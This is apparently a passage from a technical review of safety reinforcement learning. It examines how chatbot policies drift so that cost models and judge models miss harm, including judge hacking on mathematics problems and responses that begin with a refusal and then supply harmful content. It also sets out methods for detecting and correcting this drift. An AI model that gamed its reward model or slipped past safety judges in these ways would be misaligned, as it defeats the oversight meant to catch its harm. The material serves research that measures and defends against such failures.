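With Qwen3Guard as the reference, confidently passed harm became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. But its share of the remaining harm rose in 37 of 44 comparisons (11 runs under four definitions of harm).

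Selection by score alone would have made harmful responses that Jev confidently passed more common, as in the three-group example. They became rarer, so the chatbot must have learned something more general. Learning to refuse requests that led to detected harm probably also taught it to refuse some requests where Jev would have missed the harm. Recall still fell, because detected harm declined faster than missed harm.

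When Lee and colleagues replaced the probability reward with a pass-or-fail reward split at 50%, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, although Jev itself had not changed. All eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward, which left nothing to learn from, 92% of the time with the pass-or-fail reward and 70–75% of the time with probabilities. The pass-or-fail reward still lowered the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 29% to about 16%, so a benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

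Safe RLHF uses the cost model's raw score, which differs from both rewards. Scores of −5 and −10 both imply a harm probability below 1%, so the probability reward barely distinguishes them, but Safe RLHF treats the difference as a 5-point improvement. Training therefore keeps rewarding lower scores long after the probability has almost stopped changing, so Lee and colleagues' favourable result may not carry over to Safe RLHF.

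The results also varied with the reference judge. In two runs with WildGuard as the reward model, Qwen3Guard's labels showed no detectable change in confidently passed harm. The labels from gpt-oss showed a rise in both runs, in one case from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

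People found less harm than either reference judge. Two annotators reviewed 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Their final labels marked as harmful only 13.3% (interval 5% to 23%) of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both labeled a response harmful if Jev had confidently passed it. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at most one of the ten confidently passed responses that the final human labels called harmful.

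### A mathematical case with known answers

Disputed labels are less of a problem in mathematics. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school problems and rewarded them according to a judge model's estimate of whether an answer was correct. The judge never saw the reference answer. Wang calibrated each judge with a slope and an intercept on answers from the starting policy, then fixed a cutoff at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to passing an unsafe response.

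The table covers a policy with 500 million parameters and three judges of different sizes.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |

Calibrating these cutoffs on the starting policy did not keep any of them reliable. Better judges stayed reliable longer, and across Wang's 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones later. No combination improved the policy's accuracy by more than 4 points on average.

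Wang's result is much worse than Lee and colleagues' result for safety, and the tasks may explain why. A chatbot can lower its cost by learning to refuse, which is easy and usually safe. A small model cannot easily learn to solve more math problems. Even when Wang rewarded only correct answers, the 500-million-parameter policy made no detectable progress in 150 steps, so getting the judge to accept wrong answers was the easier way to earn reward. Wang also used no KL penalty. A Safe RLHF chatbot may be closer to the mathematical case when the helpfulness reward discourages refusals and no safe answer to the prompt scores as helpful.

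### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for policy shift without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give each comparison a weight based on how much more likely the current policy is to produce its two responses:

$$w=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,P_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,P_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

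Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. Training then continues with the new reward model, and the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In the language-model experiments, this update happened after every 100,000 training samples. A large reward model, rather than human judges, labeled the training data and compared the final summaries with reference texts.

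With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 62.9% under ordinary training to 73.6% with two corrections, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this gain may have little to do with the weights. In a separate comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and a second correction raised it to 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, because a few comparisons would otherwise dominate. This turns a ratio of one million between two weights into 1.01, so the weights were nearly equal in practice.

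For a cost model, a developer could weight each safety label by the ratio for its response. But this only reuses existing labels, so if the trained chatbot mostly gives a kind of answer that made up 2 of 1,000 labelled responses, full weights would make the new zero depend on those two labels. Flattened weights would avoid that but correct very little. Reweighting also requires the original policy's probability for every labelled response, which developers may not have for data from other chatbots.

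### Collecting new labels during training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) added a small number of new labels as the policy changed. Working mainly with simulated robots, they first trained a cost model on comparisons and safety labels collected in advance, then regularly labelled a batch of the current policy's runs and updated the model.

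They worry that a cost model can get every order and sign right and still underestimate average cost. This happens when a few unsafe runs have very large true costs, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not require the learned scores to match the size of those costs. To raise the scores of unsafe runs, they changed the classification term for an unsafe label from $-\log\sigma(C)$ to $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$, where $\delta > 0$.

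This change also moves the zero point. With labels alone and δ at 1, the initial setting that worked best, runs that are unsafe 41% of the time would score zero. The sigmoid of the score is then no longer the probability of an unsafe label, and the score turns positive at a slightly lower probability of being unsafe.

During training, Li and colleagues adjusted δ so that the share of runs scoring above zero matched the share labelled unsafe. This corrects an overall bias towards positive or negative scores, but the shares can match even when individual runs are misclassified. For example, ten missed unsafe runs and ten false alarms would cancel out.

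The table gives the average true cost on two navigation tasks. The middle column comes from the same method without new labels.

| Task | Cost limit | Adapted Safe RLHF | Labels collected in advance | New labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 34.9 |

New labels brought both policies within the limit but somewhat lowered their rewards. With five runs per method, the improvement on the first task is clear, but the one on the second could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changes δ and the training data together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The labels came from the simulator and had no errors, whereas labels from human annotators would have some.

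In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the new method a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The two chatbots' average cost scores were almost identical, at −3.03 and −2.97, so the average cost barely reflected the difference Gemini found. The test didn't compare the signs of individual scores with safety labels.

### A test across training checkpoints

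A developer can measure these effects by saving the policy at several points in training and testing one fixed cost model on the responses from each one. Four checkpoints and the starting policy would be enough to reveal a trend. Each should answer the same set of prompts, not used to train either the cost model or the policy. The responses should be sampled with the settings that users will get, because a chatbot may refuse in its most likely answer but comply in a less likely one.

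The evaluator should mix the responses from all checkpoints before annotation and hide the scores and checkpoint names from the annotators. If annotators labelled one checkpoint at a time, a gradual change in their standards would look like a change in the cost model's zero. An annotator who sees a score of −9 may read the response less carefully.

Random sampling would find few of the unsafe responses that the cost model misses. At a base rate of 2.45% and a recall of 86%, only 0.4% of the responses it classifies as safe are unsafe, so finding ten unsafe ones would take about 2,400 labels. The evaluator should therefore oversample responses with costs near zero, as well as confidently safe ones, and weight the results accordingly. If 750 random responses from the confidently safe group contain no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on the group's unsafe rate is about 0.4%.

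Real misses are so rare in the confidently safe group that if annotators wrongly label even 1% of safe responses unsafe, false misses will outnumber real ones. Several people should independently check every unsafe label in that group, along with a random sample of the safe labels so that the checks can catch errors in both directions. Guard models can flag extra responses to examine, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that they shouldn't replace people.

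For each checkpoint, the evaluator estimates how far the policy has moved from the start:

$$\text{distance}=\text{average of }\log\frac{P_{\text{checkpoint}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average over responses sampled from the checkpoint estimates the KL divergence, which is a better horizontal axis than the number of training steps because runs move away from their starting policies at different speeds. In Wang's experiments, one policy had moved 5 to 7 units from its start when a 3-billion-parameter judge began to fail badly, while a larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge had moved 14 to 16 units.

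The evaluator then plots recall, the false alarm rate and the fitted intercept against distance, with intervals from a bootstrap by prompt. Different causes should leave different patterns:

| What training did | Intercept | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made unsafe responses rarer, with no change within each class | falls | steady | steady |
| Selected responses by score alone | steady | falls | falls |
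| Favoured underrated unsafe responses among those with equal scores | rises | falls | usually falls |

The intercept alone can mislead, because it falls when harm becomes rarer and rises when the cost model underrates harm. If it holds steady while recall falls, the cause could be selection by score alone, or these two changes could have cancelled out. It would help to plot the unsafe responses that the cost model confidently passes, both as a share of all responses and as a share of unsafe ones, as in Lee and colleagues' study. If these responses grow as a share of all responses, the chatbot is producing more harm that the cost model misses, even if total harm is falling.

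For a method with several rounds, the test matters most at the end of each round, just before new labels arrive, because the policy has then moved furthest from the responses used to train the current cost model. If recall has already dropped at a distance of 5, for example, the developer can stop the next round there and collect labels sooner.
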